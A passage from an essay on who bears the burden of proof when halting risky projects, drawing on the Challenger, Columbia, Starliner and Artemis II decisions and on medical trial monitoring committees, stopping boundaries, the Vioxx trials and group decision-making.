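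No honest engineer could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, noted that five of the joints held on Challenger's last flight. A proof that cold makes every joint fail would therefore have been false. Boisjoly's evidence that the danger was greater outside the range of past experience was a good reason to withhold a certificate of safety, but not enough to prove that this flight would end in disaster.

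In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data available before the Challenger launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. At 13%, the shuttle would survive 87 launches in 100, but that risk was far more than enough to justify stopping if the alternative was to wait a few hours or days.

The participants also conflated two decisions with very different consequences, whether to launch the next morning and whether to adopt a temperature limit for every future flight. Mulloy's objection about April applied mainly to the permanent limit. NASA could have ordered a hold (a halt with a fixed end date) until a warmer afternoon and debated the general rule later.

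Mulloy's position had some technical support. In two tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed under rapidly rising pressure, although the apparatus was not a real booster joint. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that NASA's sharp remarks made little difference to him. The Commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

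### Poor communication or accepted deviations

In the Commission's view, the main failures were that information did not reach senior managers and that the contractor gave in to pressure. It thought the decision-makers would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the advice not to launch below 53°F.

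The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers had largely followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. O-ring erosion first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers analysed it, judged the margin safe, and recommended flying again. When similar damage appeared on later flights, they had already accepted it once, and they had to extend their earlier argument only slightly to accept somewhat worse damage. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal something the design was not supposed to do.

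Much of the Commission's own evidence fits her account. Marshall's project managers believed there was ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings. One of the charts Boisjoly presented to express his alarm also included Thiokol's reasons for continuing to fly. On the night of the launch decision, the engineers were asking colleagues to abandon a judgment they had helped form over several years.

The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. If the only problem was that the warning didn't reach Aldrich, a direct line to him would have been enough. If everyone had come to accept erosion, Aldrich might have accepted it too, especially if the warning reached him softened. Lucas heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had then agreed to launch, and he saw no reason to intervene.

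Witnesses' statements after the disaster about what they would have done are weak evidence. Lovingood's and Hardy's remarks carry more weight because they came before the launch. Both indicated that a firm "no" from Thiokol should stop it. Aldrich would therefore probably have halted the launch if he had heard the original recommendation and known that the engineers still opposed launching, but he might not have if he had heard only a summary saying that the matter was closed.

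### Would better charts have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that Thiokol's engineers reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. Their charts did not plot damage against temperature for every flight. The argument on the call focused on two damaged flights, one cold and one warm, which made temperature look unimportant.

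The link between temperature and O-ring damage is clearer when the undamaged flights are included. By the Commission's count, all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below showed heat damage or leakage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven affected would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the temperature cutoff was chosen after seeing the results.

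In 2002, the philosopher Wade Robison and three co-authors, including Boisjoly, replied that Tufte had misunderstood what the engineers knew and were arguing. They said that his plot mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and that the engineers did not have all the data he assumed. The forecast temperature was also more than 20 degrees below that of the coldest earlier flight, so even a perfect chart would have had no data near it.

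A complete chart would have answered the remark about the 75°F flight, and it might have helped Lund hold his position in the private discussion. Making one that evening would have required pooling facts from several people, which groups in experiments often do badly. But the chart would have shown only a greater risk, so it would still have been inconclusive to listeners who wanted proof that the joint would fail.

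### Columbia

Seventeen years later, the burden of proof shifted in a similar way during a flight. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its findings that August, counted three separate requests for images, none of which succeeded. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures and ended the effort when she could not find anyone who did.

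The engineers needed the images to show that the damage was serious, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would request images. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers saw it mainly as a repair job for after landing. The investigators concluded that engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. They also found that the management team had met only five times during the 16-day mission, although the rules called for daily meetings. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

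Inspecting the wing would have been valuable even though nobody could easily repair it in orbit. The investigators judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been risky but feasible if managers had discovered the damage early in the flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. Only this authority would be able to waive technical standards. Before the Challenger accident, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme, had held that power over the O-ring launch constraint. The version NASA eventually adopted gave engineering, safety and medical officials a reporting line separate from the programmes they oversee. If one of them disagrees with a programme manager, they can use a formal dissent procedure to take the dispute up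 the hierarchy, if necessary to NASA's Administrator.

The new arrangements faced an early test in June 2006. At the readiness review for the second shuttle flight after Columbia, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both registered "no go" because foam could still come off the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials did not appeal, and the mission landed safely. Unlike the objections of Challenger's engineers, their dissent reached the person with authority to decide, and he had to answer for his choice.

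### Starliner returns without its crew

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule briefly lost full control. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander, told reporters that without some recovery, the capsule might not have been controllable for either docking or a return to Earth, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

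After about two months of tests, NASA announced on 24 August that Starliner would return empty and that Wilmore and Williams would fly back in a SpaceX Dragon capsule. Precourt is a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress. According to the panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the danger remained uncomfortably high because NASA could not quantify the chance of further thruster failures. The lack of a number had weakened Boisjoly's case for waiting in 1986, but this time it was a reason not to fly the crew on Starliner. The panel praised NASA for requiring proof that the flight was safe rather than making dissenters prove it was unsafe.

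Halting was also much easier than it had been in 1986. The astronauts were already safe, another spacecraft could collect them, and the docking had completed every test objective that required a crew. Bringing them home on Starliner would have done little beyond protecting the programme, so even a small probability of disaster justified stopping.

Officials publicly encouraged disagreement. At a briefing a week and a half before the decision, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he was focused on combating "organizational silence" and accepted that hearing everyone might slow the process. The Space Review reported that officials also said there was nothing yet to dissent from, because NASA had not reached a position. That is logical as procedure, but much of the argument over the burden of proof takes place before there is a proposal, when no one can file a formal dissent.

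### What later investigations found

On 19 February 2026, NASA released a much harsher account, an independent investigation based partly on 66 interviews. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes its findings in detail. Some interviewees thought NASA had been left to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. They saw some managers' optimistic presentations as lobbying, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Interviewees also described yelling in meetings. The management team published no agendas, so staff felt they had to attend every meeting in case it decided the crew's return.

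Investigators found that leaders at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which oversaw Starliner, communicated "a posture of risk acceptance" that created division (quoted in Roberto, 2026).

The investigators' findings are hard to reconcile with the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's praise a year earlier, but the two groups may have seen different parts of the process. Panel members sat in on readiness reviews and spoke with senior leaders, whereas the investigators also interviewed line engineers. Objectors may have carried the burden of proof in the programme's daily meetings until senior officials shifted it back to those who wanted to fly the crew. Even in its favourable report, the panel said it was unclear how a management meeting led by Boeing related to a later NASA control board.

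The accounts conflict on the role of senior leaders. The panel said the leaders had stayed closely engaged. Jared Isaacman, NASA's new Administrator, said in a letter to staff that the leaders had not engaged enough to refocus the teams on safety (*Message from Jared Isaacman*, 2026). Isaacman risked little by criticizing decisions made before he arrived. But the investigators had finished their report in November 2025, a month before he took office, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

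By December 2025 the panel had become more critical too. Its main complaint was that NASA had not declared a mishap or a "high visibility close call" during the flight. Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess* quotes Precourt as saying that, without that declaration, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide.

NASA took 21 months to class the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. A flight can qualify if the spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight or if damage reaches $2 million, and Isaacman put the cost at about a hundred times that threshold. He wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the original decision not to declare a mishap. The NASA Office of Inspector General report *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety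 Challenges* attributes delays in evaluating the flight to ambiguous reporting rules. A trigger for independent review is of limited use if people with a stake in the programme can decide that it does not apply.

NASA's decision to launch Starliner with a crew had been weaker than its decision to bring it back empty. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and investigators had sometimes accepted a failure as an unexplained anomaly. NASA then agreed to fly people without resolving whether the thrusters could operate safely at the temperatures they would reach. This resembles the gradual acceptance that Vaughan described, but the schedule also mattered. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Witnesses believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew.

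The empty capsule landed intact in September 2024, but a different thruster, on the crew module, failed during the return. The Space Review reported that if the one remaining backup for that direction of control had also failed, anyone aboard would have died. The intact landing therefore doesn't show that keeping the crew off the capsule was a false alarm.

### The dispute over Artemis II

NASA faced the question of proof again with the heat shield on the Artemis II Moon flight. During the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, charred material broke away from a shield of the same kind. NASA investigated for about two years and decided to fly the Artemis II capsule as built, on a slightly different path that it believed would keep the crew safe.

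Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and NASA research scientist, objected that the agency had not first tested the new path without a crew, Scientific American reported. He also said he had spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to heed his warnings, according to an article on AccuWeather's website. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent team that reviewed the damage. In a CNN interview republished by KQ2, he called the heat shield "deviant" and said NASA would not want to give it to its astronauts, but he thought the agency understood the problem well enough to fly. The two men seem to have disagreed mainly about how far analysis could replace a flight test.

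In January 2026 NASA let both of them question its heat-shield experts. Isaacman attended much of the meeting. He said at the start that he had reviewed the data and accepted the decision to fly, according to a journalist's account quoted in *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, a Behind the Black blog post by an opponent of the crewed flight. Such a meeting can correct misunderstandings, but it tests a decision poorly because the person in charge has already endorsed it.

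The unanimous "go" in March meant that no polled official objected, but Camarda had no vote. One safe return could not have proved him wrong, since a crew facing a 1 in 50 chance of disaster would still get home 98% of the time. Even so, NASA handled this damage more openly than it had the O-ring erosion. It treated the lost material as unexpected, changed the flight plan and let outsiders examine its reasoning.

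### What technical authority and formal dissent changed

The reforms after Columbia gave objectors a recognized route past a programme manager. According to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's technical authorities had an appropriate voice in the Starliner return decision. But nobody can say how much the procedures contributed to that halt, because NASA also had a spare spacecraft and two months to decide, which would have helped under any system. The procedures would have faced a harder test if the crew had had no other way home.

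Technical authorities also need their own data. NASA bought Starliner flights as a service and took a hands-off approach to the contract, so it did not know enough about the spacecraft to certify it confidently. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the agency had only a limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight-simulator training data and had not used it. An engineer who demands proof of safety cannot judge that proof if the contractor holds most of the evidence. In February 2026, NASA reported that its safety panel still counted technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

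A right to dissent does not by itself change the standard of proof. Someone can follow every step of the objection procedure and still lose for failing to show that the vehicle will fail. The chair can prevent this by asking participants to confirm that the vehicle is safe, rather than asking for objections. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with launching, and silence let the launch go ahead. If he had asked each engineer to state that the seals were safe at the forecast temperature, Boisjoly and Thompson would almost certainly have refused, and their silence would have counted as "no go".

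## How medical research committees stop a study

Before a medical study starts, researchers have to convince an ethics committee that the risks are reasonable. Once patients are enrolling, the burden of proof shifts, and the study continues unless someone finds a reason to stop it. The ethics committee looks for such reasons, and in larger or riskier trials a data monitoring committee does too.

### What an ethics committee can do

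An American ethics committee has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. It approves a study by majority vote. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* allows the committee to stop a study that is associated with unexpected serious harm. The committee need only show the association, not that the research caused the harm. It must promptly report its decision and reasons to the researcher, the institution's officials and the head of the federal department or agency.

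Some institutions let one person suspend a study. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *113.1 Organization Policy on Suspension or Termination of IRB Approved Research* (2025) gives this power to the committee chair and the institution's responsible official, as well as to the full committee. Restarting can take longer. At UTHealth, the University of Texas's health science centre in Houston, *Suspensions and Terminations* (2008) sends a request to resume a study suspended over risk to the next full committee meeting, where members can lift the suspension, attach conditions or extend it. An institution with both rules would let the chair or official impose a short hold and have the full committee decide how long it lasted.

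The committee's main weakness is that it has limited information. Researchers and sponsors are responsible for telling it about new dangers, and it usually reviews an ongoing study only once a year. It may learn little from even an honest report of a heart attack in a 65-year-old, because it generally cannot compare treated patients with untreated ones.

Most committee members work for the institution whose research they review, and the institution earns money and prestige from that research. In a 2006 survey in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Eric Campbell and colleagues found that 36% of members at American medical schools and teaching hospitals had had a financial relationship with industry in the past year. About 15% said their committee had reviewed a study sponsored by a company they had ties to, or by one of its competitors.

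Independent commercial committees have a different conflict of interest, because the sponsor pays them and can choose another committee. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, sent three of them a proposal for a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected it, but one approved it, and a sponsor needs only one approval.

Researchers who have watched ethics committees say they put more effort into approving studies than into monitoring them. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 1998 that committees reviewed too much, too quickly and with too little expertise, and did little to oversee research once it was under way. Charles Lidz and colleagues recorded meetings at leading academic medical centres and found in 2012 that members often did not discuss every criterion that federal rules required them to apply. The sociologist Laura Stark,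 who observed meetings for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), found that members relied heavily on their own past decisions as precedents. This makes a committee consistent, but it can also lead members to repeat an early mistake, much as NASA's first acceptance of O-ring erosion made it easier to accept erosion again.

Few good figures exist on how often these committees suspend research. American institutions report suspensions to federal officials, but a count of them would be a poor measure of danger, since committees also suspend studies for breaking the rules.

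### What the overseers of Jesse Gelsinger's trial did not know

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with medicine and a strict diet. On 13 September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused his liver with an altered cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He died four days later. The trial raised the dose from one group of volunteers to the next, and he was in the group that received the highest dose.

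The FDA found that the researchers had continued the trial after earlier volunteers developed liver toxicity serious enough that the trial's own plan called for them to pause and consult the agency. They also treated Gelsinger although his blood ammonia was above the plan's limit. The consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a related virus.

The US Justice Department later alleged that reports to the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the ethics committees misrepresented what happened to patients. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital in Washington each paid a little over $500,000 to settle the case. Both maintained that they had acted lawfully.

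The trial reached its written trigger for stopping. However, the people who wanted it to continue were also responsible for noticing the toxicity, deciding whether it counted and reporting it. The university and the director of its gene-therapy institute held shares in a company that stood to profit from the institute's work. The committee was not fully informed, so it never got to decide whether the trial should continue. Even with full information, it might have let the trial go on, perhaps at a lower dose, because the earlier volunteers had recovered.

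### How a data monitoring committee works

Data monitoring committees address part of this problem by giving outsiders the results while a trial is running. The idea dates from 1967, when an advisory group to the National Institutes of Health recommended such committees for large trials. According to the FDA's summary, the group reasoned that someone had to watch the results as they accumulated, and that people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about them.

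US rules require a committee only for certain emergency studies that enrol patients without their consent. The FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness. Its 2024 guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, so the 2006 version remained in effect.

The sponsor or the trial's steering committee normally appoints the monitoring committee's members, who agree to a written charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out which questions the monitoring committee will address, when it meets, who may attend, how many members make a quorum, what data they will see and which recommendations they can make. Settling these points early matters because results that members have already seen might influence a later change.

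Meetings have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and researchers can discuss matters such as recruitment, missing data and news from other trials. They leave before the closed session, where members compare the treatment group's results with the control group's. The FDA expects only one other person in the room, the statistician who prepared the comparison. This statistician works independently of the sponsor and has no vote. The committee's voting members include a separate statistician.

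Afterwards the committee sends the sponsor a recommendation. If it wants no changes, the FDA suggests a report as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." A more detailed report could reveal which treatment was ahead, and doctors might then steer patients towards it. If the committee wants a change, it should explain why but release only the data the sponsor needs to decide.

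The committee can also recommend that the sponsor take steps short of ending the trial, such as lowering the dose, excluding high-risk patients, telling participants about a new danger, or pausing enrollment until some uncertainty is resolved. These options make it easier to act on moderate evidence, since members who would not vote to end a trial may well agree to pause enrollment.

The sponsor makes the final decision, but it must investigate whether a safety recommendation points to a danger that it has to report to the FDA. The agency also asks sponsors to tell it about every safety recommendation. If patients face an immediate hazard, the sponsor can change the trial first and seek approval afterwards.

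The FDA says committee members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving. It also advises against choosing people with strong views about the treatment. This independence is hard to arrange because the most knowledgeable specialists have often worked with companies in their field. In *Q&A* (2006), an interview with the American public broadcaster NPR, the statistician David DeMets said that requiring complete independence might reduce expertise and so harm patients.

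### Stopping boundaries

A committee that keeps checking results will eventually see some that look alarming or impressive by chance. Statisticians measure the gap between two groups with z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is roughly the difference that chance alone would typically produce. If a drug has no effect, z lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. Many researchers treat a result outside that range as statistically significant.

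The 5% chance of a false positive applies to one look at the data. In 1969 Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated how that chance grows when researchers look repeatedly and stop as soon as z passes 1.96 in either direction. It is about 8% with two equally spaced looks and about 14% with five. If the looks were independent, the figure for five would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The actual figure is lower because each look includes all the data from the previous ones.

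A stopping boundary corrects for this. It is a statistical limit set before the trial starts, and if the results cross it, the committee is expected to recommend stopping. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published one of the most widely used versions in 1979. For five equally spaced looks at the data and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, its limits are as follows.

| Look | Share of the data | Limit for z | Chance of passing it at that look if the drug has no effect |
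|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires the same total score at every look. Suppose each fifth of the data adds a random score, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if the drug does nothing. After k looks the total has a standard deviation of √k, so z is the total divided by √k. The required total is 4.56, so the limit for z is 4.56 at the first look and 4.56/√5 = 2.04 at the last.

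The boundary is therefore very strict early, when estimates swing widely, and leaves the final test almost unchanged. Stuart Pocock's alternative uses the same limit, about 2.41, at all five looks. It ends a trial sooner when a drug works very well, but a trial that finishes with z = 2.2 would succeed under O'Brien and Fleming's limits but not under Pocock's. The choice between them depends on how much the designers value an early answer.

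### Why harm needs less proof

Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, which the FDA says is usually appropriate. At the second look, for example, the committee might require z = 3.23 to stop because a drug works, but recommend stopping for harm at around 2 in the other direction.

Here too, one of the two errors usually does more harm than the other. If a committee wrongly declares a drug effective, doctors may give it to many thousands of people. If it wrongly halts a drug that seems to be hurting patients, the loss is usually smaller, because a drug doing badly halfway through is unlikely to finish as a success. Lack of benefit is enough reason to stop giving people an unapproved drug, even without proof that it is dangerous.

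Looser limits cause more false alarms. A committee that stopped a trial whenever z passed 1.96 in the harmful direction at any of five looks would halt about 7% of trials of drugs that had no effect. The problem grows when members check many side effects. Among 50 unrelated ones, two or three would by chance pass the two-sided 5% level at a single look.

Sometimes the committee should wait for stronger evidence of harm. If a drug seems to prevent deaths but cause a different serious problem, members need a good estimate of both effects before they can weigh them. The FDA therefore wants committees to see data on benefit even when their job is to monitor safety.

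In the large American trial of hormone replacement therapy, the committee used both a preset limit and its own judgment. The trial's designers thought the treatment might cause breast cancer, so they set a limit for that harm. They also created an index that combined the main benefits and harms. In 2002 the breast cancer results for combined oestrogen and progestin crossed the limit, and the index also suggested overall harm. The committee recommended stopping that part of the trial about three years early. If the index had shown a clear net benefit, the committee would have had a reason to continue despite the cancer results.

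Statisticians generally call stopping boundaries guidelines rather than rules, because a formula covers only the outcomes its designers thought of and doesn't account for news from other trials or doubts about the quality of the data. But when members are free to use their judgment, they can always find a reason to wait a little longer. With a written limit, they at least have to explain why they did.

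### CAST and the case for knowing which group is which

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, compared the drugs with placebos. Its designers were so confident that they first planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. Before seeing any results, the monitoring committee asked for a limit for harm as well.

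The committee at first chose to see the two groups only under code letters, so that members' hopes for the drugs would not bias their reading of the data. At a review in 1988, one group had many more deaths than the other, but members did not break the code. When they reviewed the data again in April 1989, they knew which group was which, and more patients had died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on placebo. The first published count was 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. The committee recommended stopping both drugs at once.

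Coding the treatment groups conflicts with using different limits for benefit and harm, because members cannot tell which limit applies. If the group with more deaths had been on placebo, members would have been right to wait for firmer proof that the drugs worked. Since that group was on the drugs, they should have needed less evidence to stop. The code protected them from one kind of bias, which was a real concern in a field so sure of its drugs, but it probably delayed the halt.

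One compromise is to identify the treatment groups only by code in the printed report and let members break the code whenever they wish. The FDA now says committees will usually receive uncoded data. It also treats results labelled "A" and "B" as though the code were already broken, because members can often guess from the side effects which group is which.

### What DAMOCLES found

The National Health Service commissioned DAMOCLES, a British study of 23 questions about monitoring committees, including whether to code the results. Grant, Altman and colleagues concluded in *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (2005) that the disadvantages of coding seem to outweigh the advantages.

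The researchers reviewed earlier writing on monitoring committees and, separately, psychological research on decisions in small groups. They surveyed published trials, recent and current trials, and the policies of major research organizations. They also interviewed experienced committee members and studied four committees that had faced difficult decisions.

The typical committee in the published trials had four members. Research on groups suggested that size seldom changes what a group decides but can affect how well it reaches the decision. In a group of three or four, one person can dominate, and the members may not cover the range of reasonable opinion. In a group of 12 or more, some people hesitate to speak, conflict is more likely and decisions may become riskier. The experienced committee members wanted no more than six people. The researchers thought four or five would suit many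 committees and noted that an odd number helps if the committee has to vote.

Grant and colleagues found that the chair has particular influence. The best chairs understand both the medicine and the statistics, draw out other members' views, and give their own only after everyone else has spoken. A committee that relies on one clinician also risks giving one person too much influence, since no other member can challenge that person's medical judgment.

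The study favoured reaching decisions by discussion, unanimously where possible. It described voting as a way to help a group reach consensus after a full discussion, and warned against using a vote to cut the discussion short. It also advised committees to agree on their standard of proof in advance and to meet early in the trial to discuss hypothetical results, when members can say what number of deaths would worry them before they know which side the number will favour.

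Much of this advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Most of the research on groups did not involve monitoring committees, and a few case studies cannot show that a committee of five makes fewer mistakes than a committee of eight. Grant and colleagues called for more research on how real committees make decisions.

### Two committees and one drug

Two committees saw signs of the same danger in Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), so it is an unusual chance to compare them. In 1999 Merck began VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took Vioxx and half took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx caused fewer ulcers and less bleeding.

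*Timeline* (2007) describes what the VIGOR committee saw and decided. In October 1999 the stomach results looked good for Vioxx. By 1 November, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. According to the minutes, "while the trends are disconcerting, the numbers of events are small", and the committee voted to continue and meet again in a month. In December it learned that the risk was still twice as high on Vioxx. It again voted to continue, but asked Merck for a plan to analyse the heart problems before the trial ended.

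The numbers were small but informative. If the two drugs had been equally risky, each of the 120 affected patients would have been about equally likely to come from either group. The value of z is then (79 − 41)/√120, or about 3.5, and a split that uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. That z value would have crossed the O'Brien-Fleming limit for the second of five looks, a limit meant for benefit. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because members noticed the problem among many possible side effects and had no analysis plan for it.

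The committee later said it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart problems or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, also describes the result as inconclusive because the trial had no placebo group. The clinical-trials expert Curt Furberg objected that there was little evidence that naproxen protects the heart. To explain the whole difference between the two groups, naproxen would have had to cut the risk almost in half, while aspirin reduces serious vascular events in high-risk patients by about a quarter.

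Under either theory, a patient on Vioxx was more likely to have a serious heart problem than one on naproxen. The committee's uncertainty about the cause was a good reason to study the question further, but a weaker reason to keep giving people the drug with the higher heart risk. But Vioxx was also preventing harm. By the end of the trial, 16 patients on Vioxx had suffered the most serious stomach complications, compared with 37 on naproxen. A reasonable member could have wanted to see the final balance of harms and benefits.

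Merck resisted the request for a separate heart analysis and wanted to combine the results with those of other studies. The committee's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted. In February 2000 they agreed to count only heart problems reported by February 10, at least a month before the last patient left the trial. There were 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and four in the naproxen group. Three of those in the Vioxx group came too late to count, and the paper published that November left them out. The researchers said they had followed a cut-off date set in advance. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that Merck had apparently chosen the date shortly before the trial ended, and that it fell a month before the cut-off for stomach problems.

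The committee was also poorly separated from Merck. Weinblatt and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock, according to a form he completed in February 2000. The next month, while some patients were still taking the drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR Trial* (2006) quotes NPR's finding that a Merck employee attended all the committee's meetings, including the private ones, and wrote the minutes. Weinblatt answered that he had exercised independent medical judgment and that the committee had finished its work before he took the contract. A Merck lawyer said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion.

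Nobody has shown that money or the employee's presence changed a vote, and Weinblatt did press Merck for the analysis it did not want. But with the employee present, members could not discuss Merck in private. Current FDA guidance would rule out both the shareholding and the employee's presence.

The second trial, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. According to Karha and Topol, it involved 2,600 people with no history of heart disease, who were to take either Vioxx or a placebo for three years. In September 2004, about two months before the planned end, its monitoring committee advised Merck to stop the trial. Merck withdrew the drug from the market roughly a week later, on 30 September according to NEJM Journal Watch. In the published results, 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular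 Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* puts the excess at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients.

The statistical signal in APPROVe was weaker than the one the VIGOR committee had seen, with a z of about 2.7 after allowing for differences in how long patients stayed in the two groups. But the control group in APPROVe took a placebo, which cannot protect the heart, so a protective effect in that group could not explain the difference. People in APPROVe also had less to gain from Vioxx, because they were taking it to avoid a possible future problem, and by 2004 several other studies had linked the drug to heart attacks. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a good control group makes it easier to act than that one committee had more courage than the other.

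Between the two trials, Merck did an internal analysis of two others in people with Alzheimer's disease or failing memory. In April 2001 it counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. Merck now had the placebo comparison that the VIGOR committee had lacked, but no outside group was responsible for reviewing it. At least one of the trials had no monitoring committee.

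A trial committee's duty is mainly to the people in its trial. The VIGOR committee was weighing the risks of Vioxx to some 8,000 participants, but the much larger harm fell on people outside the trial. About 20 million Americans took the drug before it was withdrawn, and a study in *The Lancet* later estimated that it gave 88,000 of them heart attacks.

### Decisions without randomized data

Launch managers and company directors rarely have anything like a placebo group, since they may be judging a single rocket or product. The exact limits in a stopping boundary are then meaningless, because nobody can calculate how often chance alone would cross them. This can be a problem in medicine too. RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reported that the device industry's trade group AdvaMed criticized the FDA's draft for overlooking trials without control groups. The draft does say that a committee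 can be useful in a trial that compares its patients with past ones, but gives little advice on how to judge the results.

Other boards can still set limits in advance, as medical committees do. A board can write down which test result or type of failure will trigger a halt while it has no stake in the answer, as AI developers try to do with capability thresholds. Gelsinger's trial shows that someone other than the project's staff should check whether the trigger has been reached. A board can likewise have an independent analyst prepare the evidence, and discuss it after management has left. It can require less proof for a short hold than for cancelling the project.

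Just as repeated looks at the data raise the chance of stopping a study by mistake, repeated safety tests raise the chance that an unsafe product passes by luck. Suppose an unsafe product has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If the team runs five independent tests and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 23%. A board should therefore ask how many times the team ran the test and see all the results.

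Monitoring committees are hardest to copy in projects that move quickly. Many meet only once or twice a year, and the FDA warns that a committee may be of little use in a trial that ends before its members can meet. The agency suggests building pauses into the schedule, for example before each increase in dose, so that the next step waits for the committee's review.

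## How small groups weigh evidence when time is short

An independent statistician prepares a comparison for a trial's monitoring committee, but most boards have to piece the evidence together by talking, sometimes in a single meeting. Even capable members acting in good faith can reach a decision that their combined information does not support.

### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three directors must decide whether to start selling a new heart device. Of ten equally important facts, four favour going ahead and six count against it. Every director knows the four favourable facts from the briefing pack. Each has also learned two of the unfavourable facts elsewhere, perhaps from a surgeon or a former employee.

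| | Facts for going ahead | Facts for stopping | Private view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6 | Go ahead |
| Director 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8 | Go ahead |
| Director 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9, 10 | Go ahead |
| All three together | Four facts | Six facts | Stop |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem whose right answer appears only when members pool facts that each of them holds alone.

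Discussion may not solve the problem, because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each director has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A fact known to all three then comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and a fact known to only one comes up 40% of the time. On average the directors hear 3.1 favourable facts and 2.4 unfavourable ones, so the discussion favours going ahead. Afterwards each director still knows all four favourable facts and an average of 3.6 unfavourable ones. On average, the facts each director knows favour stopping only if directors mention more than half of what they alone know.

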